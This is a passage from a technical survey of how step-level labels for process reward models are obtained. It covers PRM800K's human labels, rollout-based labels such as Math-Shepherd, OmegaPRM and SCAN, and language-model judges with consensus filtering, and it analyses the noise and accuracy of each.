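Because of the new split, a PRM trained on PRM800K has learned from graded solutions to 90% of the original MATH test problems. Any benchmark built on that test set is therefore likely to overlap with the PRM's training data. ProcessBench is one such benchmark, so before Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K, they removed every training sample whose problem also appeared in ProcessBench.

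### What the dataset cannot show

All the solutions in PRM800K came from one GPT-4 model, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a reward model recognizes the mistakes that other models make. Partly for this reason, Zheng and colleagues used 12 different models to write the solutions for ProcessBench. The phase 2 labels in PRM800K also do not record any repair after the first error.

PRM800K is also a poor test of how well models locate errors, despite its size. Such a test needs complete solutions with known error positions, but the phase 2 solutions in the test set all end at the first error, so a model could score well by always guessing the last step. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 usable solutions, all from the phase 1 test set, compared with 3,400 in ProcessBench.

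The third restriction is the subject, mathematics. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 fields to test a PRM that they describe as trained on PRM800K. They had a language model write 16 solutions to each question and weighted the votes by the PRM's scores. Compared with plain majority voting, this raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only 0.35 in law and 0.2 in history. The human labels are probably not the cause, because a PRM trained on rollout labels for mathematics also helped little outside mathematics and closely related sciences. Training on mathematical data with either kind of label seems to teach a PRM mainly to check mathematics.

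### How many of the labels are wrong

In Birch-san's record, the grader made two clear mistakes at step 8. One candidate for that step claimed that 26 is a three-digit integer, and the grader rated it neutral. Another claimed that every integer of the form 8n + 2 has two digits, which is false from n = 13 onward. The grader rated it neutral too, after rating an almost identical sentence negative. The record is from phase 1, before the screening test, and one record can't show how common such mistakes are.

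Other users also had doubts about the dataset. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists one question titled "Incorrect trainning data?" and another about the correctness of the step-level ratings. A third user asked what a null rating means. In Birch-san's record, the step that the grader wrote has a null rating.

An actual error rate is harder to find. Zeng and colleagues write that PRM800K is "estimated to achieve around 80% accuracy", but their only source is a discussion on GitHub, where OpenAI hosts the data. They cite the figure to show that their own labels, which a language model produced, are about as good. They checked 90 solutions by hand and estimated that roughly 75% of their solutions had correct labels.

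The 80% figure is too poorly documented to tell whether it also refers to whole solutions or to individual labels. If it refers to whole solutions, most individual labels are still right. PRM800K has nearly 11 labels per solution, so if labeling mistakes were independent, about 98% of labels would have to be correct for 80% of solutions to have no labeling mistakes. If it refers to individual labels, one in five is wrong, and very few solutions have no labeling mistakes.

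The data OpenAI released makes a better audit possible. The unfiltered set includes a code for each grader and the quality-control questions, which many graders answered, so researchers can measure how often graders agreed on the same solution.

Later studies give less direct evidence about label quality. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) took one solution to each of 1,000 PRM800K problems and tested whether the text helps predict that a grader found an error, controlling for length, number of steps, subject, difficulty and generation. The text should clearly help, because it contains the errors. The study's main method gave a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and three other methods gave values between 0.23 and 0.30. This is weak evidence against the labels, though, because the test used a numerical summary of each problem and solution's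 text, which can easily miss a wrong exponent.

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) comes closer to a re-audit. It used a DeepSeek reasoning model to label PRM800K steps by type of error, separating faulty mathematics from inconsistency with earlier steps. The researchers discarded steps that a human had marked as negative but in which the model detected no error. That removes some mistaken human labels, but it also removes correct labels for errors too subtle for the model to detect, which may be the most valuable labels in the set.

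Wrong labels affect some kinds of PRM more than others. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly flipped PRM800K labels, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label. A PRM that outputs only a score for each step was highly sensitive to the flips, while one that generates its verdict as text was less sensitive. Unlike these random flips, human mistakes probably cluster on the hardest steps, where a PRM most needs good labels.

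### How researchers use PRM800K now

PRM800K is still a common source of training data. About 345,000 of the roughly 400,000 training examples in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* come from it. Zeng and colleagues trained two PRMs on it and used one as the starting point for a reward model covering many subjects. The extra mathematics training improved results on mathematics questions and did not worsen them in other subjects.

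Most of these projects discard the distinction between neutral and positive labels. Zheng and colleagues treated both as correct when they trained their PRM, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* counts both as free of errors. This loses little information, since graders seem to have applied the distinction unevenly.

Researchers also use the human labels to judge cheaper labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares rollout labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set and finds that they correlate poorly, however many rollouts the researchers sampled. When a human label is wrong, these comparisons count a correct rollout label as an error, so they somewhat overstate how bad rollout labels are.

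Using one dataset for both training and testing eventually causes conflicts. PRMBench, another test of process reward models, takes its material from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) had to exclude every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

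## The case for estimating step correctness from rollouts

PRM800K took at least six months of skilled grading and covers one subject. Wang and colleagues argue that a program can replace the graders wherever problems have reference answers. They say the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, so a good step is one from which a solver can still reach the right answer. To test a step, a developer has a model finish the solution several times from that point and counts how often the answer is correct. The idea comes from game-playing programs, which can judge a position by playing it out to the end many times.

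### From final answers to step labels

The method needs a problem with a reference answer, a written solution split into steps, and a model to continue it, which Wang and colleagues call the completer. For each step, the completer reads the prefix and writes $N$ continuations, or rollouts, that end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. If $a^*$ is the reference answer, the hard and soft labels for step $i$ are:

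$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label passes a step if any rollout succeeds, and the soft label is the share that succeed.

Suppose we run eight rollouts from each step of solution B to the baker's problem. Step 1 correctly finds 24 rolls, and seven of its rollouts reach the right answer of 5, so its soft label is 0.875 and its hard label is 1. Step 2 wrongly adds the 9 sold rolls to get 33. Seven of its rollouts answer 11 bags, but one corrects the sum and answers 5, so the soft label falls to 0.125 while the hard label is still 1. If no rollout from step 3 reaches 5, both labels there are 0, and the hard labels place the first error at step 3 instead of step 2.

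At each step, the target for Uesato's ORM is whether the solution went on to reach the reference answer. This amounts to a soft label computed from one rollout. Averaging over eight rollouts reduces the effect of chance on the label.

### The Math-Shepherd labels and a check against people

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates. They then used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, to generate eight rollouts for each step. This produced labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions, together over four times as many as in the unfiltered PRM800K. They trained their PRM on the hard labels for convenience, since an ordinary language model can learn to output one of two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential".

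To check label quality, the researchers graded 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four rollouts per step matched the human labels 86% of the time. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with reference solutions, scored between 61% and 76%. Accuracy fell with more than four rollouts, and the researchers suspected that more wrong steps were being labeled correct.

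The 86% is limited evidence about the dataset. The check covered 160 steps, so the margin of error is about five percentage points. All of those steps came from GSM8K, although most of the dataset's solutions are for MATH, and the check used a completer ten times the size of the one that labeled the dataset. The labels were also markedly worse when the completer had not trained on the questions in the check. Wang and colleagues infer that a completer should train on the questions in advance.

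### Choosing solutions and training solvers

Wang and colleagues first used the PRM to choose among 256 solutions per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Solver | Test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
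| LLemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beats the ORM in every row, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH-500. The larger gaps on harder problems fit what Uesato's and Lightman's teams found with human labels. On a 33-question Hungarian school exam, the PRM's choices scored 9 marks more than the ORM's, out of 100.

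The reinforcement-learning results matter more, because Lightman and colleagues never trained a solver on PRM scores. Wang and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train Mistral-7B with a reward at the end of each step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With the ORM's score as the only reward, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Training with the ORM alone gave about three-fifths of the improvement, and the step labels added the rest.

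After this training, using the PRM alone to choose among Mistral's MATH-500 solutions solved 41.1% of the problems, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores solved 43.5%. Wang and colleagues think the PRM had become too weak for the improved solver. A developer with a computer cluster can at least label the new solver's solutions without recruiting graders again.

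### The statistics of eight rollouts

Let $p$ be the chance that a single rollout from a given prefix reaches the right answer. If the $N$ rollouts are independent, the hard label is positive with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

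On a hard problem, the completer might reach the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability $0.95^8$, so the hard label for that step is wrong about 66% of the time. On an easier problem, the completer might correct a wrong step 20% of the time. At least one of the eight rollouts then succeeds about 83% of the time, and the wrong step is labeled correct.

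Extra rollouts make it less likely that a correct step fails but more likely that a wrong step passes. With 32 rollouts, the correct step passes 81% of the time, but the wrong step almost always passes. This would explain why accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues added rollouts on GSM8K, where the problems are easy and rollouts probably often recover from a wrong step.

False alarms also add up over a solution. A correct step with $p = 0.3$ has only a 6% chance of rejection, but five such steps in a row have a 26% chance of at least one rejection. Under first-error labeling, a single false rejection is enough to put the error at the wrong step.

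A soft label from $N$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the prefix's chance of success. For eight rollouts, that is 0.18 at $p = 0.5$, 0.14 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.05$. At $p = 0.5$, the label falls in the range from 0.25 to 0.75 about 93% of the time, which is a wide range for a training target. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

To account for this sampling noise, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM on the count itself, $K$ successes out of $N$, instead of treating the ratio $K/N$ as exact. The PRM outputs a distribution over $p$. The mean is the step score, and a second number describes how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The loss is the negative log-probability that this distribution gives to the observed count, so it penalizes a prediction far from the observed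 ratio more heavily when the prediction is confident. When choosing among 16 solutions to problems with images, this PRM beat one trained on ratios by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. Some of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead reduces the noise by running more rollouts on steps whose estimates are uncertain.

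Neither method can correct the labels of the two steps in the example above. The soft label averages 0.05 for the correct step and 0.20 for the wrong one, so it tends to rank the wrong step higher, and more rollouts make that ranking more consistent. Very low success counts don't distinguish the steps either, since exactly one success in eight rollouts happens 28% of the time for the correct step and 34% of the time for the wrong one. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that steps labeled correct because of very few successes mostly behave like mislabeled wrong steps, because the completer succeeded for incidental reasons such as a later self-correction. Dropping these steps would remove those errors, but also some correct steps from hard problems.

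### Finding the first error by binary search

Labeling every step wastes rollouts if the aim is only to find the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster method, OmegaPRM. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeed, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all fail, the search moves to the first half. It keeps halving until one step is left.

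Suppose a 16-step solution first goes wrong at step 11. Binary search tests the prefix ending at step 8, where some rollouts succeed, then step 12, where all fail. It then tests step 10, where some succeed, and finally step 11, where all fail. With eight rollouts per test, these four tests take 32 completions, while testing all 16 steps takes 128. Testing the steps in order and stopping at the first failure would also save some completions, taking 88 here and about 68 on average if the error were equally likely at any step.

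Binary search works only if the tests are reliable, and Luo and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or negatives. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half for good. For example, if the mistake is at step 11 but the completer recovers from it when tested at step 12, the search moves on to steps 13 to 16 and misses it. Exhaustive labeling can produce the same wrong labels, but some show up as contradictions, as when rollouts fail at one step and succeed at the next. Binary search skips most of the steps that could expose such a contradiction.

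To reduce these errors, Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each training question 32 times and dropped any that it always or never solved. The filter is mild, since a question that the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of being kept.

OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts in a tree, so that a later search can start from any of them. Each state $s$ in the tree is a problem with a partial solution, and $\text{MC}(s)$ is its soft label. The program favors a rollout $r$ with a wrong answer if it has a high value of

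$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \times 0.9^{\,\text{length}(r)/500},$$

where length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 500-token failure from a state where six of eight rollouts succeeded scores 0.76, and one from a state where only one succeeded scores 0.49. The program thus concentrates on mistakes that the model usually avoids. A further term in the selection rule favors states that it has rarely visited.

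With the same amount of computation, exhaustive labeling produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. For a 16-step solution, binary search accounts for a factor of only about four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Many of OmegaPRM's labels must share problems and opening steps, which makes them less informative than the same number of independent labels. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the 15 million labels.

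They report that the method raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%. Majority voting over 64 solutions reached 67.2% without a reward model, so weighting the votes by PRM scores added 2.2 points. For Gemma 2 27B, the weighting added 3.5 of the 15.9 points gained.

Other developers have reused the method. *MM-PRM* (2025) applied it to 10,000 school mathematics problems with images, using at most 1,000 rollouts per problem, and obtained about 747,000 step labels. It trains on soft labels because a low success rate may only mean that the problem is hard or ambiguous, and a cutoff would still mark the step as incorrect.

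The evidence on whether hard or soft labels work better is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on each. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on 3 million examples, but hard labels did much better when they kept only the half on which a language-model judge agreed with the rollouts about where the error was. They think noise had hidden the difference. That is plausible, since a hard label the judge agrees with indicates whether the step is correct, while a soft label still varies with the difficulty of the problem.

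### The objection that rollouts measure the completer

Zhang and colleagues object that a rollout label estimates a particular completer's chance of success. A PRM trained on such labels becomes a value model, which predicts whether a solution will succeed, when it should judge whether the current step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* similarly argues that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it.

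Rollout labels depend on how strong the completer is. Given "24 + 9 = 33" in solution B, a weak completer will probably divide 33 by 3, while a strong one may use the problem statement to correct the sum. The step is wrong either way, but it is more likely to be labeled correct with the strong completer. A stronger completer rejects fewer correct steps but accepts more wrong ones.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven Qwen models with human labels from PRM800K. The hard labels' accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. A general model with 32 billion parameters scored 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion scored 65.5%. These figures are far below the 86% from GSM8K. The two comparisons use different problems and completers, and some of the human labels are wrong, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the GSM8K result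 does not carry over to competition mathematics.

A supporter of rollouts can accept all this and still argue that the chance of success is worth knowing. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if a developer using reinforcement learning rewards each step by how much it changes that chance, a quantity called the advantage, the best policy under this reward is also the best under the original outcome reward. Rewarding the chance itself, as a soft label does, can lead to a worse policy. For example, a step that lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.6 is rewarded with a soft label of 0.6 but penalized with an advantage of −0.3. Advantage estimates are noisier, however, because each is the difference between two soft labels. When both labels are near 0.5 and each comes from eight rollouts, the difference has a standard error of 0.25.

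*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) collects both kinds of label. A language model marks whether each step is correct, and rollouts estimate the chance of success. But rollout labels are a noisy substitute for correctness labels when a developer needs to know where a solution went wrong, and several teams have tried to reduce the noise.

### Correcting the labels

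A simple remedy is to compare completers. *Athena* (2025) keeps only steps that get the same label from a strong completer and a weak one. This probably discards some correct but difficult steps, because only the strong completer can finish the solution from them.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* corrects the labels in two stages. In the first, a language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether the rollout reached the answer by explicitly revising the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In solution B, the one lucky rollout after step 2 would no longer cause that step to be labeled correct. For the completer that labeled the training data, this stage raised label accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3%.

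The second stage deals mainly with correct steps that the rollouts mislabeled. The researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score the same steps. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score. They then retrain and repeat, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, which measures how often a model finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a correct one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything or nothing. The average F1 was 30.4 with the original rollout labels, 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

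In one of the paper's examples, a solution claims that 481 is prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. In another solution, the original PRM gave a correct conversion from base 3 a score of 40.3, and the final PRM gave it 89.1.

This is a substantial improvement, but the first stage relies on a language model as judge, which is a concession to a rival view. The second stage assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is usually wrong. That works for scattered errors, but if the completer makes the same kind of error throughout the data, the PRM learns it too, and its predictions match the wrong labels.

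In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) correct the labels without an outside judge. They first ran four completers on the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions, where experts had marked the first error. They also measured each completer's self-confidence on a question, which is how often it solves that question from scratch. When self-confidence was low, the completers tended to report errors too early, because they failed even from correct prefixes. The labels were cleaner when self-confidence was high, and most of the remaining mistakes placed the error slightly later than the real one.

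SCAN therefore runs rollouts only on wrong-answer solutions to questions that the completer usually solves. It accepts right-answer solutions to such questions without further tests, which saves many rollouts. Steps up to two places before the reported error get the label $\min(c_t/\text{SC},\, 1)$, where $c_t$ is the share of rollouts that succeed after step $t$ and SC is the completer's self-confidence. Earlier steps get ordinary hard labels.

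Suppose a completer solves a question 80% of the time, and all its rollouts fail from step 5 on. If 60% succeed after step 3 and 20% after step 4, dividing by the completer's self-confidence (the 80%) gives those steps labels of 0.75 and 0.25, while steps 1 and 2 get 1. The low label for step 4 reflects the chance that the real error is there. The division also keeps a step from being penalized just because the question is hard.

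Ding and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter completer to produce 101,000 training examples with 6% of the usual inference compute. A PRM trained on them reached an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, and adding data from two larger completers raised this to 59.1. The same base model trained on the Math-Shepherd data scored 28.9. But SCAN's PRMs still flag many correct solutions to hard problems as wrong. The better of the two passed only 47.8% of the correct solutions from OlympiadBench, while a PRM trained on PRM800K passed 87.3%. SCAN leaves questions with low self-confidence out of its training data, and self-confidence is lowest on hard problems.

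### Estimating progress without rollouts

Rollouts are expensive because the completer has to write out every continuation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, skip the writing and read the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. Their method, CPMI, asks how far a step shifts those probabilities toward the reference answer $a^*$ and away from $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_M$. For problem $q$ and step $s_i$, the score is:

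$$r_i = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid q, s_i)}{p(a^* \mid q)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde a_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde a_m \mid q)}$$

In the baker's problem, suppose 11 is the only wrong answer considered, and the model initially gives 5 and 11 a probability of 0.10 each. After the correct subtraction in solution A, the probabilities are 0.40 for 5 and 0.05 for 11, so the score is log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.1. After the wrong addition in solution B, they are 0.05 and 0.50, so the score is about −2.3. Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per problem, sampled from the model where possible, and averaged over four wordings of the prompt. They then rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and used them as soft labels to train a PRM.

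The wrong answers are essential. Lee and colleagues measured how often a PRM ranks a correct step above an incorrect one. The rate was 0.765 with both terms in the formula, but fell to 0.419, worse than guessing, with only the reference-answer term.

On a subset of 10,000 solutions, CPMI cut labeling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98% compared with eight rollouts per step. A PRM trained on CPMI labels for the full set of 80,000 solutions scored an average F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 with rollout labels for the same solutions. Its ranking figure of 0.765 was barely above the 0.759 for rollouts, so the savings are better established than any gain in label quality. CPMI's scores were noisy for the first step, when the model is still far from an answer. A hybrid that uses rollouts for that step and CPMI for the rest reached an average F1 of 36.8 in 30% of the time full rollout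 labeling takes. Lee and colleagues tested only one size of PRM and did not use it for reinforcement learning.

Zhang's objection still applies to CPMI, because the score depends on the probabilities one model assigns to possible answers. CPMI also gives little credit to a correct step that leaves those probabilities unchanged, such as a restatement of the problem. Like rollouts, it needs a reference answer, and Luo and colleagues say this requirement is why their own method does not extend to open-ended tasks.

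## The case for letting a language model grade the steps

Rollouts test a step by completing the solution from that point many times and checking the final answers against a reference. A language model can instead grade the step directly, as a human would, so it needs no reference answer and reads the solution only once. It can also explain its verdict, so a researcher can see why it rejected a step.

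A model judge can also catch trace errors. In the face-mask solution, the second step contains the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day", but rollouts from it still reach the right answer of 12, so the step is labeled correct. A judge that reads the step could reject it because of that claim.

All this depends on the model grading well. The best judge models now grade most competition mathematics well, but researchers have often used much weaker models to label large datasets.

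### What the judge sees and what it returns

Zhang and colleagues published the prompt they used with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It contains the problem and the solution, with each paragraph in its own numbered tags, but no reference answer. The model has to analyze each paragraph in order, recalculating where that helps. If it finds an error, it has to describe the cause, suggest a correction and skip the remaining paragraphs. Its response has to end with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect".

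For solution B to the baker's problem, a good judge would confirm that 4 × 6 = 24, then point out that the baker sold 9 rolls and so has 15 left, not 33. It would stop there and conclude "Incorrect". The prompt doesn't require the judge to give the number of the wrong step, but the last step it analyzes is the wrong one.

Asking a model to label every step can locate the first error more accurately than asking for that error directly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on olympiad solutions that mathematicians had graded step by step. They asked each judge either to name the first wrong step or to label every step, and in the second case took the first step labeled wrong as the judge's answer. Labeling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B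 from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labeling every step forces a closer look at each one, which helps only models that can make use of it.

A more recent prompt, from *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), resembles the first phase of PRM800K. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate for the next step. GPT-5.6 rates the candidate's validity and progress separately, then labels it positive, neutral or negative. A positive step must be essentially sound and make substantial progress. The model also returns a confidence figure and a two-to-four-sentence justification. The paper uses the labels to steer a model's reasoning, not to train a PRM, but the grading task is the same.

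Some teams use a smaller model as the judge. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) compared three candidate judges with legal experts on 200 Chinese cases and chose the open Qwen3-32B, which agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did. Other teams run a judge during training instead of labeling a dataset in advance. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a fixed judge labels each step of solutions that reach the right answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error, and only useful steps receive a reward.

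### Keeping only the solutions on which two sources agree

Consensus filtering combines a judge with rollouts. Zhang and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Run eight rollouts from each step and give the step a hard label. The first step from which no rollout succeeds is the rollouts' first error.
2. Have the judge read the same solution and find its own first error, if any.
3. Keep the solution if both sources name the same step, or if neither finds an error. Otherwise discard the whole solution.

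Solution E, a new solution to the baker's problem, correctly finds 24 rolls and then 15, but multiplies by 3 in the last step and answers 45 bags. Some rollouts from each of the first two steps succeed, but none from the third do, because the solution has already given its answer. The judge also marks step 3 as incorrect, so solution E stays in the dataset, with the first two steps labeled correct and the third labeled incorrect.

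The rule drops solution B because its hard labels put the first error at step 3, while the judge puts it at step 2. The judge is right, but the rule can't determine which source is correct.

This procedure kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions in one experiment and half of 3 million in another. Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on the 40% located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000.

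Discarding so many solutions can help because the two sources are less likely to agree on a wrong step than on the right one. Suppose each source locates the error correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random among five wrong steps. If their mistakes are independent, both are right for 36% of solutions and both pick the same wrong step for only 3.2%. The filter therefore keeps 39% of the solutions, and 92% of those have the error in the right place.

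Suppose instead that whenever either source is wrong, it names the step just after the real error. The two sources then agree on the wrong step for 16% of solutions. The filter keeps 52% of solutions, but only 69% of those have the right label. If the two sources also made their mistakes on the same solutions, the filter would keep every wrong label, so a high retention rate is not evidence that the labels are good.

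The late-error case is realistic. The rollouts placed solution B's first error too late, and a judge that misses a plausible mistake may flag an error only when the consequences become obvious. The judge and the completers in this experiment also came from the same model family, Qwen2.5. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

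The reference answer provides some independence, because the rollouts depend on it and the judge never sees it. If a judge passes every step of a wrong-answer solution, the rollouts will almost always disagree by the last step, and the solution goes. Right-answer solutions lack this protection. If the judge catches the bad step in the face-mask solution, the sources disagree and the solution is dropped. If it misses the step, the solution stays in with every step marked correct. The filter thus removes most of the trace errors that a judge can find and keeps the ones it can't. (The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained this way still caught more trace errors than other open PRMs, so the loss was evidently not fatal.)

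### How judges compare with people

Zhang and colleagues also report several judges' results on ProcessBench. The table gives the percentage of first errors found and the percentage of correct solutions passed, which the F1 score combines. Omni-MATH is one of the olympiad-level sets.

| Judge | GSM8K, errors found | GSM8K, correct passed | Omni-MATH, errors found | Omni-MATH, correct passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
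| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 | 96.9 | 36.6 | 90.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 |

The first row shows the model that did the labeling. It found barely a third of the errors in olympiad problems, so without the filter the data would have included many wrong steps labeled as correct.

Newer models do better, though not uniformly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports average F1 scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 87.9 for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. GPT-5.4-Instruct's name suggests it ran without extended reasoning, which may partly explain its lower score.

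ProcessBench solutions come from fairly weak models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems, and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps. When language models graded the steps, GPT-5 had a step-level F1 of 85.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 26.4. The weak judges failed in the same way, by marking nearly every step correct.

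The mistakes that the model graders accepted were plausible. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, but the human graders rejected them.

Studies of whole-proof grading find the same leniency in stronger models. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had 48 experts score proofs of university-level problems from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the scores by up to 0.18 on average and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named a student's key error and still gave too high a score. A step-by-step format might help in such cases, because a judge that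 has named an error only has to mark that step as wrong.

Judges can also be too strict. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on 87% of ratings of solution quality, but a model agreed with them on only 67% and 63%. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did, and it demanded more explicit reasoning. It sometimes marked students down for departing from the instructor's solution, the bias Lightman and colleagues feared when they withheld reference solutions from their graders.

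The check on GPT-5.6's labels is encouraging but weak. Two computer science PhD annotators reviewed 200 of them and both accepted 86.5%. They saw the model's label and justification instead of grading each step blind, so a fluent justification could have swayed them. The sample also left out neutral labels, which are probably the hardest to get right.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than it seems

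Taking a vote among several judges gives limited protection against errors, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. When their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $n$ carries about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than about five. Switching model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even worse ratio, with nine judges providing two effective votes.

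These panels did not grade mathematical steps, so the exact figures may not carry over. The underlying problem should still apply, because an error that all the judges share produces no disagreement to detect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that averaging does not remove such an error.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, avoids some of this by having models solve the problem instead of grading solutions. Four models from different developers each solve it once, without seeing the candidate solutions, and Liu takes the most common answer. Liu compared this jury with other ways of choosing among 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

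| Method | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 | GPQA (198 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 36.7 | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| One model grades its own solutions | 30.0 | 93.2 | 26.3 |
| Jury | 56.7 | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 56.7 | 98.6 | 53.0 |

Letting a model grade its own work did worse than choosing its most common answer, which is a reason not to label solutions with the model that wrote them. But the AIME set is tiny and the GPQA scores are strikingly low for such models (guessing among four options gets 25%), so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

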